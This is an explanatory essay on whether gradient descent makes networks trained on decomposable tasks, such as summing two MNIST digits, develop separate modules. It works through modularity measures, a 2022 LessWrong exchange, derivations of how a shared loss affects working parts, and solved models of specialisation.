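# Does training on decomposable tasks make neural networks modular? What gradient descent does to the parts

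## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network consists of many simple units connected by weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Modularity is the degree to which a network's units divide into groups that do different work. Designers can build this division into a network. It is less clear whether training produces it unaided, even when the task can be split into subtasks, because the layout of an ordinary network doesn't require its units to group by subtask.

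A network could be trained to take two images, each of one handwritten digit, and output the sum of the digits. The images might come from MNIST, a standard collection of labelled digits. A person would read each digit and then add them. The network could work the same way, with one group of units identifying the left digit, another identifying the right, and a small third group adding the results. It would then have to learn ten shapes on each side and one rule of addition.

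A network could also get every sum right without containing a digit reader. There are only a hundred pairs of digits and nineteen possible sums. A middle-layer unit might respond when the left image has a closed loop and the right image has a long vertical stroke, and push the output slightly towards some sums and away from others. Thousands of such units could together produce 8 for a 3 and a 5. The two networks would give the same answers on the training examples.

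The difference matters to anyone who wants to inspect or change a network. An engineer could inspect the tidy network's left reader on its own, repair it if it confuses 1 and 7, or move it into another system that has to read digits. In the mixed network, repairing how it reads left-hand sevens may well disrupt how it reads right-hand ones.

### One error for every weight

Training starts from random weights and uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For the digit task, a natural choice is (s − t)², where s is the network's output and t is the true sum. Gradient descent computes how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times on different examples. Backpropagation computes all those rates of change in one backward pass through the network,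 using the chain rule of calculus.

Suppose the network already has the tidy form, so that the left reader outputs a, the right reader outputs b, and s = a + b. Then for a weight w in the left reader and a weight v in the right reader the rates of change of the loss are

2(s − t) × ∂a/∂w  and  2(s − t) × ∂b/∂v.

The factor 2(s − t) is the same in both. It depends on the error of the sum, regardless of which reader caused it. The remaining factor measures how much changing a weight changes its own reader's output. Every weight is therefore adjusted using the same error, even if its reader was right. If the digits are 3 and 5 and the readers output 3 and 4, the sum is one too low, and the next step raises both outputs, including the correct 3.

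A loss like this, which scores only the network's output, is called a final-answer loss. Training all the parts at once on such a loss by gradient descent is called end-to-end training. There are two obvious ways to avoid relying on end-to-end training to separate the parts. Intermediate supervision adds a separate loss for a sub-result, such as (a − 3)² for the left reader in the example above. This requires knowing what the sub-result should be. Architectural enforcement builds the separation into the network's layout, for example with two sub-networks that each receive one image, or with a router that assigns inputs to different "expert" networks.

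Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, note that modular networks often outperform non-modular ones on tasks from visual question answering to robotics. Researchers usually credit this to a better fit with the compositional structure of real problems. The paper also describes how to exploit a task's modularity during training as an open problem. Networks designed to be modular perform well, but this is not evidence that gradient descent would find such networks.

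### What counts as a part

A task is factorisable if its answer can be computed by doing mostly independent sub-calculations and then combining their results. In the digit-sum task, reading the left digit is one sub-calculation and reading the right digit is another. A task can be factorisable whether or not the networks that perform it are modular. There may also be more than one way to factorise a task. For example, the sum of two digits can also be computed by working out separately whether it reaches ten and what its last digit is. A network with no part that reads the left digit might therefore still have parts, but divided in a way that people wouldn't think of first.

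A part, or module, is a set of units or weights that does one sub-calculation and little else. This definition covers what the set does and, implicitly, how separate it is from the rest of the network. Researchers have tended to measure these two properties by different methods.

Structural modularity concerns the wiring. A network has it if its connections fall into groups, dense within each group and sparse between groups. The usual measure comes from the study of graphs and goes by the letter Q. Given some division of the units into groups, Q is the share of connections that lie inside the groups, minus the share that would lie there by chance if one rewired the network at random while leaving each unit its number of connections. For connections without a direction,

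Q = Σ [ e/m − (d/2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups, m is the number of connections in the whole network, e is the number inside the group, and d is what one gets by counting the connections at each unit of the group and adding up the counts.

A network of six units illustrates the calculation. Units 1, 2 and 3 all connect to one another, as do units 4, 5 and 6, and a single connection joins 3 to 6, making seven connections in total. If the two triangles are the groups, each has three connections inside it, and its units' connection counts add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Each group therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. A worse division puts units 1, 2 and 4 in one group and units 3, 5 and 6 in the other. Only three of the seven connections then lie inside a group, the counts add up to 6 and 8, and Q is about −0.08. Putting all six units into one group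 always gives a Q of exactly zero.

Q depends on how a network is divided as well as on the network itself, so researchers search for the division with the highest Q and report that value. This search finds a positive Q in many randomly wired networks, so a score means little until it is compared with the scores of random networks of similar size.

Neural networks are more complicated than these simple graphs. Their connections have sizes and signs, and in an image-processing network a single connection between two channels may be a grid of numbers. Researchers have to choose how to convert these into link strengths. Common choices are the size of the weights, the correlation between the activity of two units, or the sensitivity of one unit's output to another's. None of these is clearly the right one, and a network can show significant modularity under one measure and none under another.

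Even after that choice, the graph may not show how much information passes between the parts. Suppose a unit in the left reader sends its output h, with weight 2, to each of two intermediate units, which pass what they receive to the right reader with weights +1 and −1. The right reader receives 2h − 2h = 0, so no information crosses, although the graph shows four strong links between the readers. Similarly, if a constant term keeps a unit below its threshold, the unit never switches on and its connections carry no information, but they still count towards Q. The graph can also understate dependence, because one weak link may carry the single number on which the other part depends.

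Two groups can share information, in the sense that the activity of one predicts the activity of the other, without exchanging any. If the training pairs often showed the same digit twice, for example, the two readers' outputs would often match even with no connection between them. To detect an exchange, one has to intervene by forcing one group's activity to values it would not have taken on that input and seeing whether the other group responds.

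### Testing what a part does

A network has functional modularity if removing or isolating one set of weights affects one sub-calculation but not the others.

The simplest test is ablation. The researcher switches off a set of units, or fixes their outputs at an average value, and records what goes wrong. In the digit network, one could switch off the units suspected of reading the left digit, then change one image at a time. If changing the left digit from 3 to 4 no longer affects the output, but the same change on the right still moves it by one, those units were reading the left digit. If both responses degrade, the units were helping to read both digits.

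To make a weight mask, the researcher freezes the trained weights and learns an on/off switch for each one, so that the weights left on still perform one chosen sub-calculation. Doing this once for each digit yields two sets of weights, and their overlap indicates how much of the network the two readings share.

Both tests have weaknesses. Ablation puts the network into a state that never arose in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state itself. A mask search can choose from so many weights that it may assemble a working circuit the intact network does not use. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either result alone.

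Parts of a system that are structurally separate may not have separate functions. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an added loss term, the "clusterability loss", that pushes a network during training to form clusters that do not interfere with one another. The clusters formed, and they reduced how much of the network an analyst has to search when tracing a computation. But automated interpretability methods, which use software to characterise what units respond to, did not find that the clusters were obviously specialised. The ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, is a comparable case in biology. *Evolution of Modularity*, an essay on the origins of biological modularity, points out that most of the ribosome's pieces have no obvious function of their own.

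I would be a mistake, then, to read a high Q as proof that a network has a left reader and a right reader.

### The 2022 exchange

A short version of the question of what training does to the parts came up in the comments on "Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity", posted on 4 April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much informal work on AI safety. The post belongs to a series that Callum McDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, attributes to a team of himself, Lucius Bushnaq and a member named Avery. The team started at the AI Safety Camp, mentored by the researcher John Wentworth, and wanted to know how to measure modularity and which conditions favour it in any learned system. They were motivated partly by the hope that an AI system's goals might be located in a separate part of it, where people could find them. The post reported setbacks, including a failed attempt to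 replicate a well-known result from simulated evolution.

A commenter whom Bushnaq addresses as Simon proposed that factorisable tasks might favour modular solutions because these are easier to find. He argued that training n networks of size N/n should take less computation or less data than training one network of size N, since the number of possible weight settings grows exponentially with the number of weights. For example, if each of 20 weights can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ settings to search. Splitting the weights into two parts of ten and searching each part separately reduces this to 2 × 10¹⁰, which is five billion times fewer. Simon added that this could explain modularity only if the conditions for using the advantage are regularly present.

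The figure overstates the case for gradient descent, which follows a slope and does not try settings one by one. Bushnaq raised a different difficulty, replying that the comparison with n small networks fails because the optimiser still has only the original loss, which measures the modules' aggregate performance. If module three is doing very well and module five very badly, and the answer depends on both, the loss is high, and the optimiser will readily move module three away from its optimum because nothing in the loss identifies it as one. The saving in the arithmetic above came from scoring each half alone. If the two halves can only be scored together, every setting of one has to be tried with every setting of the other, and the count returns to 10²⁰.

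Bushnaq's objection is to the step from "independent parts would be easy to train" to "training will produce independent parts". Like the hypothesis, it assumes that modules three and five already exist. He did not think the objection ruled the hypothesis out, and in the same comment he conjectured that the sheer number of parameters might push an optimiser towards weakly interacting parts. With too many interactions to tune, the optimiser might find good solutions only by setting many of them to zero. This could explain how modules form in a network whose random initial weights contain none.

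In his answer to Simon, McDougall agreed that training would be much easier if the designer enforced the separation in the architecture. But he said it was "kinda the whole question" whether training on factorisable tasks selects for modular systems when nobody enforces modularity. He thought it plausible that sections of biological networks, which can be physically separate, sometimes evolve in isolation, but he did not think this provided a mechanism.

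He then suggested that Bushnaq's difficulty might be avoided if the loss rewarded parts of the sub-calculation as well as the combined output. The digit example entered the thread here, as a network that learns to add two MNIST digits and might also earn reward for recognising each of them. McDougall guessed that something similar happens in biology, since an organ that was useful only when complete would face too many evolutionary hurdles. The first eyes, he wrote, were little more than patches that detected bright light, and selection at that stage favoured good brightness detection even without a sharp image. He was unsure whether brightness detection counts as a sub-task of vision.

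The digit proposal and the evolution of the eye reward intermediate steps differently. In the digit network, a designer would add a reward for an intermediate result that has no value of its own, and would have to know beforehand that individual digits are the right intermediate results. Brightness detection needed no added reward because it helped the animal find its way and avoid predators, so the final outcome, survival, already rewarded it. The eye is closer to a case of easy goals followed by harder ones. If a network does develop two clean digit readers under intermediate supervision, the supplied digit labels are at least partly responsible, so the result would be weak evidence about what a final-answer loss does by itself.

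### What "selected for" can mean

All three commenters borrowed their vocabulary from evolution, where selection means that some members of a varied population leave more descendants than others, so their traits spread. Gradient descent normally changes one network step by step, with no rival networks to select among. One could loosely treat the possible next steps as the candidates and the slope of the loss as the test of fitness, but this compares small changes to the weights rather than finished modular networks with finished mixed ones.

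If both networks get every sum right, the loss doesn't distinguish between them either, so minimising it doesn't favour moving from one to the other. We also can't assume that the mixed network must do worse. Bushnaq observed in another comment that optimisers tend to connect everything to everything and still reach a good loss. He took this as a sign that the intuition against doing everything at once is mistaken, at least when success means only a good score. So if gradient descent favours modular solutions, it must be for some reason other than a better final score on the training examples.

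Training could favor one kind of solution over another because it takes far fewer steps to reach, even if both are equally good in the end. Training stops when the loss is low enough, so people will find the faster kind. McDougall suggested elsewhere in the thread that a modular organism might train faster and so reach a good solution first, even if being modular gave it no advantage at the time.

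Or it could come from how much of the space of possible initial weights leads to modular solutions. If training from most random starting points ends in a modular solution, then most trained networks will be modular, even if none of them got there quickly.

The last possibility is that modular solutions are more stable during training. Each training step usually uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep changing even after the average loss has stopped falling. Many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at every step. These disturbances may move a network from one kind of solution to another. If they move networks out of modular solutions less often than out of others, modular solutions would become more common as training went on, regardless of how common they were at the start.

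These claims need separate experiments. To test for speed, one records how many steps each kind of solution takes. To test for starting points, one trains many networks from different random weights and counts how many end up modular. To test for persistence, one continues training a network that is already modular and checks whether the parts survive. The counts also need a baseline. If 30 networks out of 100 develop separate digit readers, this may be due to the task or to the layout of the network, which would have produced some grouping on any task. Comparing them with untrained networks, and with networks of the same layout trained on a task that does not factorise, would help to distinguish these explanations.

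## What a shared loss does to a part that already works

Bushnaq objected that an optimiser that uses only the final error will move a good part away from its optimum because some other part is bad. We can calculate whether this happens in small enough cases. The derivation below is our own, so it needs checking.

Suppose one part computes f from an input x1, and another computes g from an input x2. The correct sub-answers are f* and g*. The two inputs vary independently, the parts share no weights, and the loss is half the squared error of the final answer (the half cancels a factor of 2 later). E[ ] means an average over the training examples. At the start, f is exactly right and g is not. Suppose also that each part can change its output on one input without changing it on the others, which real networks can do only roughly.

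### When the answer is a sum

If the final answer is f + g, as in the digit task, the slope of the loss with respect to f's output on a particular x1 is

(f − f*) + E[g − g*].

The first term is f's own error on that input, which is zero at the start. The second is g's average error. Since x2 is independent of x1, this average is the same for every x1, so g's errors push f's output up or down equally on all inputs and can't make f confuse a 3 with an 8. A single pair of images can still move a correct reading, but over many pairs g's low readings offset its high ones, leaving only the average error.

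Suppose f is correct and g is 3 too high on every input. The loss has the same slope with respect to each part's output, so if both parts learn at the same rate, their outputs fall by equal amounts until the errors cancel. The loss is then zero, with f 1.5 too low and g 1.5 too high. The left reader, f, now outputs 1.5 for a 3 and 6.5 for an 8. It is no longer at its optimum, but its outputs for the ten digits are still all different, and adding 1.5 to each would correct them.

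The loss itself has a form that explains this. Let a and b be the mean errors of f and g, and let V and W be the variances of those errors, meaning how much they differ from input to input. With independent inputs the loss equals

½ [V + W + (a + b)²].

V depends only on f and W only on g, so the final-answer loss scores each part separately except for a single number, their combined offset. The objection assumed that the loss scores the two parts only together. For a sum over independent inputs, that is true only of the offset.

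### When the answer is a product

Now let each sub-answer be +1 or −1 and let the final answer be their product. For example, each of two images might show an arrow pointing left or right, and the network has to output +1 if the arrows agree and −1 if they don't. The slope with respect to f's output is

f × E[g²] − f* × E[g g*],

which at f = f* becomes f* × (E[g²] − E[g g*]). If g always outputs +1 or −1 and is right with probability p, then E[g²] is 1 and E[g g*] is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Gradient descent therefore shrinks f towards (2p − 1) times f*. As before, the damage has the same form on every input, but now it changes f's scale and not its offset.

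If we hold g fixed for now, as if it learned much more slowly than f, each step with a step size of 0.1 moves f's scale a tenth of the remaining distance to 2p − 1.

| How often g is right (p) | Scale of f at the start | After ten steps | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.5 |

At p = 0.75, f shrinks to half its scale but keeps all its signs, so it still gives the arrow's direction correctly. At p = 0.5, where g is no better than chance, f shrinks towards zero, and the objection is right that a perfect part decays because its partner is useless. Below p = 0.5, f ends up with every sign reversed. This makes sense because g is then wrong more often than right, and two reversed answers multiply to the correct one.

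f is harmed much less if g can learn too. While f is still correct, the final error is f* × (g − g*), whose square is (g − g*)², so g gets the same loss as it would from intermediate supervision. Starting from p = 0.5, with both parts taking steps of 0.1, f's scale falls to about 0.74 after seven steps and then climbs back towards 1 as g becomes accurate. Under the same conditions, f doesn't flip even if g starts out mostly wrong. The harm to f therefore depends on how fast g learns relative to f. If g's task is much harder, f's scale may shrink most of the way to zero before g improves, and g learns more slowly when f's scale is small.

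With more than two parts, the correct signal to any one of them is multiplied by 2p − 1 for each of the others. Four other parts that are each right 60% of the time reduce it to 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. The shrinking term stays at full strength because it depends on the squares of the other outputs, which are all 1. So a perfect part alongside these four loses its scale about as fast as it would next to a single guessing partner. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a related bound for products of signs, in which the information the gradient carries about the sub-answers shrinks exponentially with the number of factors.

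### Correlated inputs and small batches

The result for the sum was good partly because the two digits were independent. If they aren't, the slope contains g's average error given x1 instead of its overall average error, and this can vary with x1. Training then distorts f to compensate.

Suppose that half of the training pairs show the same digit twice and the right digit is random in the rest. The right reader, g, reads every 7 as a 1, an error of −6. When the left digit is a 7, the right digit is also a 7 in 55% of cases, so g's average error is −3.3. For any other left digit, it is only −0.3. If g stays fixed, the left reader, f, will learn to read a 7 as 10.3 and raise its other readings by 0.3. Its offset is then no longer constant, and its reading of a 7 is 3 too high relative to its other readings.

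If g can learn, the random pairs eventually undo the damage, because no distorted version of f gives the right sum on all of them. If the training set contained only matching pairs, the damage would remain. At equal learning rates, the left reader would end up reading a 7 as 10 and the right reader would end up reading it as 4. Every training sum would be correct, and the fault would appear only when the network received a 7 paired with a different digit.

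Small batches cause a milder form of the same problem. Even if g's errors average to zero over the whole training set, they don't within a single batch, so each step moves f a little at random. When the outputs are added, f's own error term pulls it back. If g's errors have a standard deviation of 3, the step size is 0.1 and each step uses one example, f's output on a given digit eventually varies around the right value with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging over n examples of that digit in each step divides this by √n. The variation also shrinks as g improves.

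Batch noise affects the product more because its signal can be so weak. With four mediocre partners, the signal averages 0.0016, but on any one example it is +1 or −1. The signal only becomes as large as its sampling error when averaged over about 390,000 examples.

### Parts that feed other parts

In both examples so far, a fixed rule, addition or multiplication, combined the sub-answers. In most networks another trained part combines them, and then f no longer has a single correct value. Any consistent code works if the part downstream can decode it. The left reader could output twice the digit if the adder halved what it received, or 9 for a 0, 8 for a 1 and so on if the adder decoded that.

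This weakens the objection somewhat, because f can change without getting worse. Suppose that f outputs the right number and the next part multiplies it by 0.2 instead of 1. Gradient descent with small, equal learning rates raises both factors until their product is 1, which happens when f's scale is about 1.26 and the multiplier is about 0.79, and neither value is a mistake. But during training the gradient for f contains the downstream multiplier, so a downstream part that is still random pushes f in directions that have little to do with reading digits. These pushes may also be very weak. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, put four untrained modules on top of a trained digit reader and found that the network failed to learn but the reader's filters survived.

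### Shared weights

Nothing in an ordinary network keeps the weights of f and g separate. When the parts share weights, an update that corrects g also changes f directly, even if f has no error and the final loss is an ordinary sum.

Let J be the error of f measured on its own and K the error of g measured on its own. Each has a gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to all the shared weights. A step of size η that reduces K changes J by approximately

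−η × (∇J · ∇K),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With two shared weights, let ∇J be (2, 1) and ∇K be (1, −3). The product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a step of 0.1 that improves g makes f's error worse by about 0.1. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call this product the interference between two objectives, constructive if it is positive and destructive if it is negative. Elsewhere in this text, interference means only the destructive kind.

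For two examples passing through one network, Bengio and colleagues split the term into the two errors and a factor that measures how far the same weights control both outputs, so the errors alone do not determine the term. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026), on the training of image generators, notes that the gradients can conflict even when the two errors point the same way, because the network's weights can turn one direction into another.

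The formula is awkward for the objection because ∇J is zero when f is exactly right, which makes the product zero whatever g is doing. A first step still displaces f, but the harm grows with the square of the step size, so the first-order term misses it. The product shows a conflict only after f has left its optimum. A researcher who measured interference when a part first became perfect would therefore conclude, wrongly, that the part was safe.

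Sharing can also help. Both digit readers need to detect strokes and curves, and a step that improves a shared stroke detector for one will often improve it for the other. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) treats this as a trade-off in which more sharing gives examples more scope both to help and to harm each other. Shared weights don't have to cause conflict, though. *Frequency Switching Mechanism for Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that gradients from different image tasks stay close to perpendicular on the weights they share, so their dot product is near zero, but the method was designed to reduce conflict.

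Bullinaria (2001) writes in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* that a hidden unit serving two outputs is likely to receive contradictory corrections to its incoming weights, and so to perform worse than separate units would. He adds that an efficient learning algorithm should still be able to deal with the contradiction.

### How far the objection holds

Bushnaq was right that gradient descent will change a part that already works. How much this matters depends mostly on how the network combines the sub-answers. If it adds them and the inputs are independent, the good part's output only gains a constant offset and some noise, which matters little. The problem is serious when the network multiplies the sub-answers and several are poor, when the sub-problems nearly always vary together in the training data, or when gradients conflict on shared weights. In the product case,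 the bad parts must also learn slowly for the damage to last, because otherwise they learn from the good part's signal and the good part then recovers.

All of this concerns parts that already exist. If the objection fails for sums, training on a sum needn't destroy two existing digit readers, but it might not create them either. If the objection holds for products, that alone doesn't favour mixed solutions over modular ones, because a mixed network has to learn from the same weak signal.

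### Moving targets and the herd

Neural network researchers had described versions of this problem about thirty years before the 2022 exchange. In *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, Fahlman and Lebiere (1991) gave two main reasons why backpropagation was so slow, and called one of them the moving target problem. Each hidden unit has to find a useful role while every other unit is changing too. It receives only its inputs and an error signal from the output, and the problem that signal defines keeps changing. Fahlman and Lebiere thought this was part of the reason training slowed down so sharply in networks with more layers.

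Fahlman and Lebiere's main example, the herd effect, starts from units without roles. Suppose a network has to do two subtasks, A and B, and any of its hidden units could do either. If A produces the larger error, most of the units move towards A. Once several of them have solved it redundantly, only B's error is left, so they all move towards B and the network loses its solution to A. Fahlman and Lebiere say that in most cases the units eventually split up and cover both subtasks, so their complaint is mainly that this can take a long time. The herd effect also depends on the units staying similar to one another. Random starting weights make them different, but Fahlman and Lebiere observed that these differences tend to fade during training.

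Their remedy was to keep most of the network fixed during training. Cascade-correlation begins with no hidden units and trains only the direct connections from input to output. When the error stops falling, the algorithm trains a candidate unit so that its activity correlates as strongly as possible with the remaining error. It then adds the unit to the network, permanently freezes its incoming weights, and retrains the output connections. Later units can use the frozen unit's output but can't alter the unit, so a feature detector, once built, "is never cannibalized", as Fahlman and Lebiere put it in the conference version.

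They tested the algorithm on the two-spirals problem, in which a network has to assign each of 194 points to one of two interlocking spirals. It succeeded in all 100 runs and took 1,700 passes through the data on average. The best earlier results they cite, on a network of fixed shape, were 20,000 passes with standard backpropagation and 8,000 with quickprop, a faster variant that cascade-correlation also uses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the new algorithm also grew its own network and chose each unit from a pool of eight candidates. The spirals also don't divide into obvious sub-calculations, so the experiment shows that the algorithm learns faster but not that it preserves parts better.

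Freezing also has drawbacks. The algorithm freezes a unit because it correlates with the remaining error, whether or not it does one sub-calculation correctly, and a unit frozen too early stays wrong. In some tasks, early layers also can't learn anything until later layers are in place. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) constructs an example from parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd or even. The units are too simple for a single layer to have any correlation with the answer, so layer-by-layer training starts with a gradient of exactly zero. With more layers above, the gradient is informative, and end-to-end training solved the task in small experiments.

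### Experts that compete

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, met the coupling in a system that already had parts. Several small "expert" networks received the same input, and a gating network decided how much weight to give each one. Earlier designs had blended the experts' outputs and scored the blend:

error = (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)²,

where d is the desired output, oᵢ is the output of expert i and pᵢ is its share of the blend. To reduce this error, each expert has to cancel whatever the others have left over. Jacobs and colleagues point out that when one expert's weights change, the leftover error changes and so do the corrections to all the rest. They called this "strong coupling" and found that it tends to produce solutions that use many experts for each case.

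They proposed to score every expert on the whole answer:

error = Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)².

Suppose the desired output is 8, one expert outputs 8, another outputs 2, and each has a share of one half. The blend is 5. Under the blended error, both experts move up, even though one was already right. Under the new error, the expert at 8 stays where it is, the expert at 2 moves up, and the gating network shifts weight towards the expert at 8. One expert can still affect another by changing the shares, but it can't reverse the direction of the other's correction. In their simulations, Jacobs and colleagues used a logarithmic version of the new error that corrects the best-fitting expert fastest early in training.

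The test task was to use two measured frequencies to distinguish four vowels, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data, while ordinary networks with six or twelve hidden units needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them reached 90% accuracy on the test speakers. Only two or three experts stayed active in any run, and in the run that the paper illustrates, one expert handled one pair of similar vowels and two others handled the other pair. This is good evidence that competition can produce a division of labour that nobody specified. It is weaker evidence about coupling, because the paper compares the mixtures with single networks, not with the same experts trained on the blended error.

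*To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2019) notes that earlier papers disagreed about whether a shared loss helps or harms networks whose outputs are averaged. It blends the gradients from joint and separate training in adjustable proportions to find out when each kind of training is appropriate.

Neither competition nor separate training applies directly to the digit sum, because both require each network to produce the whole answer. That suits a task whose examples fall into different kinds, such as one pair of vowels and another. Adding two digits needs both readers on every example, since neither can produce the sum from its own image. Scoring the left reader alone would need intermediate supervision.

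## Solved models of how networks specialise during training

The derivation above started from existing parts. To find out whether training creates parts, we have to follow the weights from their random start to the end of training. For most networks nobody can do this with equations, but researchers have found exact or nearly exact solutions for a few simplified kinds.

### Deep linear networks

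In a deep linear network, each unit outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs, so adding layers doesn't let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't. Training is still complicated because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for small starting weights of a convenient form and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.

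The solution splits the training data into patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with some strength s. Suppose a network has to output 2x1 and x2 when it receives x1 and x2. The data then contain two patterns, with strengths 2 and 1. Each pattern enters the hidden layer through a weight a and leaves it through a weight b, and the network has learned the pattern when the product u = ab equals s. If a and b start out equal, u grows at the rate

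du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where the learning rate sets the unit of time. Growth is slow at first because u itself is small, then steep, and then it levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to s. If both patterns start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its final size at time 1.9, when the weaker one has reached only 4% of its own. The weaker one gets halfway at time 3.5. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in simulations that started from small random weights, and in one nonlinear network, though they warn that the nonlinear match probably depends on the task.

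In this solution each pattern grows independently of the others, but the patterns need not be in separate units. With two hidden units, one could carry the pattern from x1 and the other the pattern from x2. Or the first pattern could raise both units together, while the second raises one and lowers the other. Both arrangements give the same outputs and train at the same speed, but in the mixed one, removing either unit damages both patterns. Gradient descent on a linear network doesn't favour the separate arrangement, and random starting weights will almost always lead to a mixed one.

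### Rules mixed with memorised labels

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) applied the linear solution to a family of datasets that a network can learn in more than one way. One dataset contains eight objects, each large or small, square or circular, and red or blue. For each object, the network receives these three features, coded as +1 or −1, and an individual label, which is an input that is on for that object and off for the rest. It has to output some of the features again, which the paper presents as left and right turns on the way to the object, and an individual output label. Other datasets in the family have more features, more labels or stronger labels.

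A network can predict the turns correctly from the features, the labels or both. Jarvis and colleagues call the mapping systematic if the turns depend only on the features and the output labels only on the input labels. Systematic networks need less data because the features vary in only three independent ways. Four objects chosen at random therefore have a 91% chance of determining the rule for all eight, whereas a network has to see every object to learn all the labels.

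The paper proves that a network without built-in modules never learns the systematic mapping on any dataset in the family. The features and the labels both predict the turns, so they belong to the same pattern in the data, and gradient descent strengthens them together. The proof doesn't establish that the mixing is large. By our calculation from the paper's set-up, the features' share of each turn is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + kr²), where n is the number of features, k is the number of labels per object and r is the size of each label. With three features and one label of size 1, the features supply 8/9 of each turn and the label supplies 1/9. With ten features, the label's share is below a thousandth.

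Building modules into the architecture solves the problem only if the designer divides the network in exactly the right place. Giving the turns and the output labels separate hidden layers isn't enough, because the input labels still influence the turns. The mapping becomes systematic when the designer also separates the inputs, but the mixing returns if any output labels share a module with the turns.

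To test this in nonlinear networks, Jarvis and colleagues placed three MNIST digits side by side and trained image networks to name each digit and to pick the whole number from a thousand possibilities. In an ordinary network, the error on the digits couldn't finish falling until the error on the whole numbers was low. A network with separate halves for the two outputs named the digits almost perfectly, including on test images, but all three digits passed through the same half. The theorem and the experiment both concern how a general rule separates from memorised labels, and neither shows whether the part of a network that reads one digit separates from the part that reads another.

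### Why shared pathways win

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, added gates to linear networks. The gates switch units or connections on or off for each example, and with suitable gates the network can perform nonlinear tasks. They set the gates by hand, so the theory covers how the weights develop once the gates are in place.

In their main task there are M kinds of input and M kinds of output, and the network must convert any kind of input into any kind of output. Gates select the input layer and output layer that an example needs, and every example passes through a common middle layer. The gradient for a weight sums the contributions of every pathway through it. With ten kinds of each and all 100 conversions in the training data, ten pathways contribute to each input layer and 100 to the middle layer, so the middle layer learns faster.

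A network could also perform the task with 100 separate middle sections, one for each conversion, and still reach zero training error. Saxe and colleagues calculated that when P conversions share a section, the middle weights learn at a rate proportional to P and the outer weights at a rate proportional to √P. For weights of the same size, sharing one section among all 100 conversions therefore makes the middle weights learn 100 times faster than no sharing, and the outer weights ten times faster.

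If one network contains both kinds of pathway, they compete because they reduce the same error. Pathways that start with small weights grow slowly at first and then quickly, so the shared pathway can remove nearly all the error while the separate ones are still close to zero. This leaves little gradient to make the separate ones grow.

Sharing develops only if enough conversions use the same section. In simulations with ten kinds of input and output, it developed reliably once the training data covered about 40% of the conversions, and the network could then perform the others without training on them. Experiments with digits and small photographs gave a similar threshold. The starting weights also had to be small. Large random weights already provide enough features to fit the data with little change, so no shared representation forms.

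This offers a mechanism for the idea that training finds modular solutions because they are faster to learn. In the digit sum, a unit that detects a 3 on the left is useful for ten of the hundred pairs, while one that detects a 3 on the left and a 5 on the right is useful for only one. If the same counting applies, training should favour the first unit. But a unit that responds to several left digits and several right ones may be useful for more pairs than either. The theory predicts that training favours the most reusable units, which don't always do a single sub-calculation.

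### Nonlinear networks and the fastest solution

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to ordinary nonlinear networks. They studied ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is in effect its own gate. For a given task, they looked for a gated linear network that had few gating patterns and matched the ReLU network's output throughout training.

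They began with a task of four examples that a network can classify perfectly in two ways. It can check whether two of the inputs match, or it can use a straight boundary along a third input, where a gap of 2Δ separates the two classes. They calculated how fast a gated network would learn each solution, and ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed the loss curve of the faster one. The switch between solutions came at about Δ = 0.82. Below that, the networks learned the more complicated solution although the simple boundary was still available. This is clear evidence that speed alone can decide which solution a network learns.

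Their larger task bears more directly on whether networks form separate parts. A network receives an item and one of three contexts, and has to output the item's properties. Some properties are the same in every context, and three other groups each apply in only one. A person might design one part for the common properties and one for each context. The ReLU network behaved like a gated network with four pathways, but each context-specific pathway was active in two contexts and contributed to all three groups of properties. The other pathways cancelled out the errors this caused in any one pathway. A pathway that is active in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as one active in a single context, which helps to explain why this arrangement reduces the loss fastest.

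Jarvis and colleagues describe the result as structured but "not strictly modular". It is not functionally modular, because removing one pathway would upset the balance in more than one context. The tendency to reuse units grew with the number of contexts and hidden layers. This is the most direct negative result among the solved models, since nobody built the sharing in and the task had an obvious division. However, the task's contexts have much in common, and sub-calculations with nothing in common would offer less to reuse.

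### Consistent directions

A network might keep two factors apart without giving them separate units. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied a task with two binary factors, which they call shape and colour. They measured how hidden activity changes from circle to square, first among red objects and then among blue ones. Their score, α, is the cosine of the angle between these two changes. It is 1 if the network represents shape in the same direction whatever the colour.

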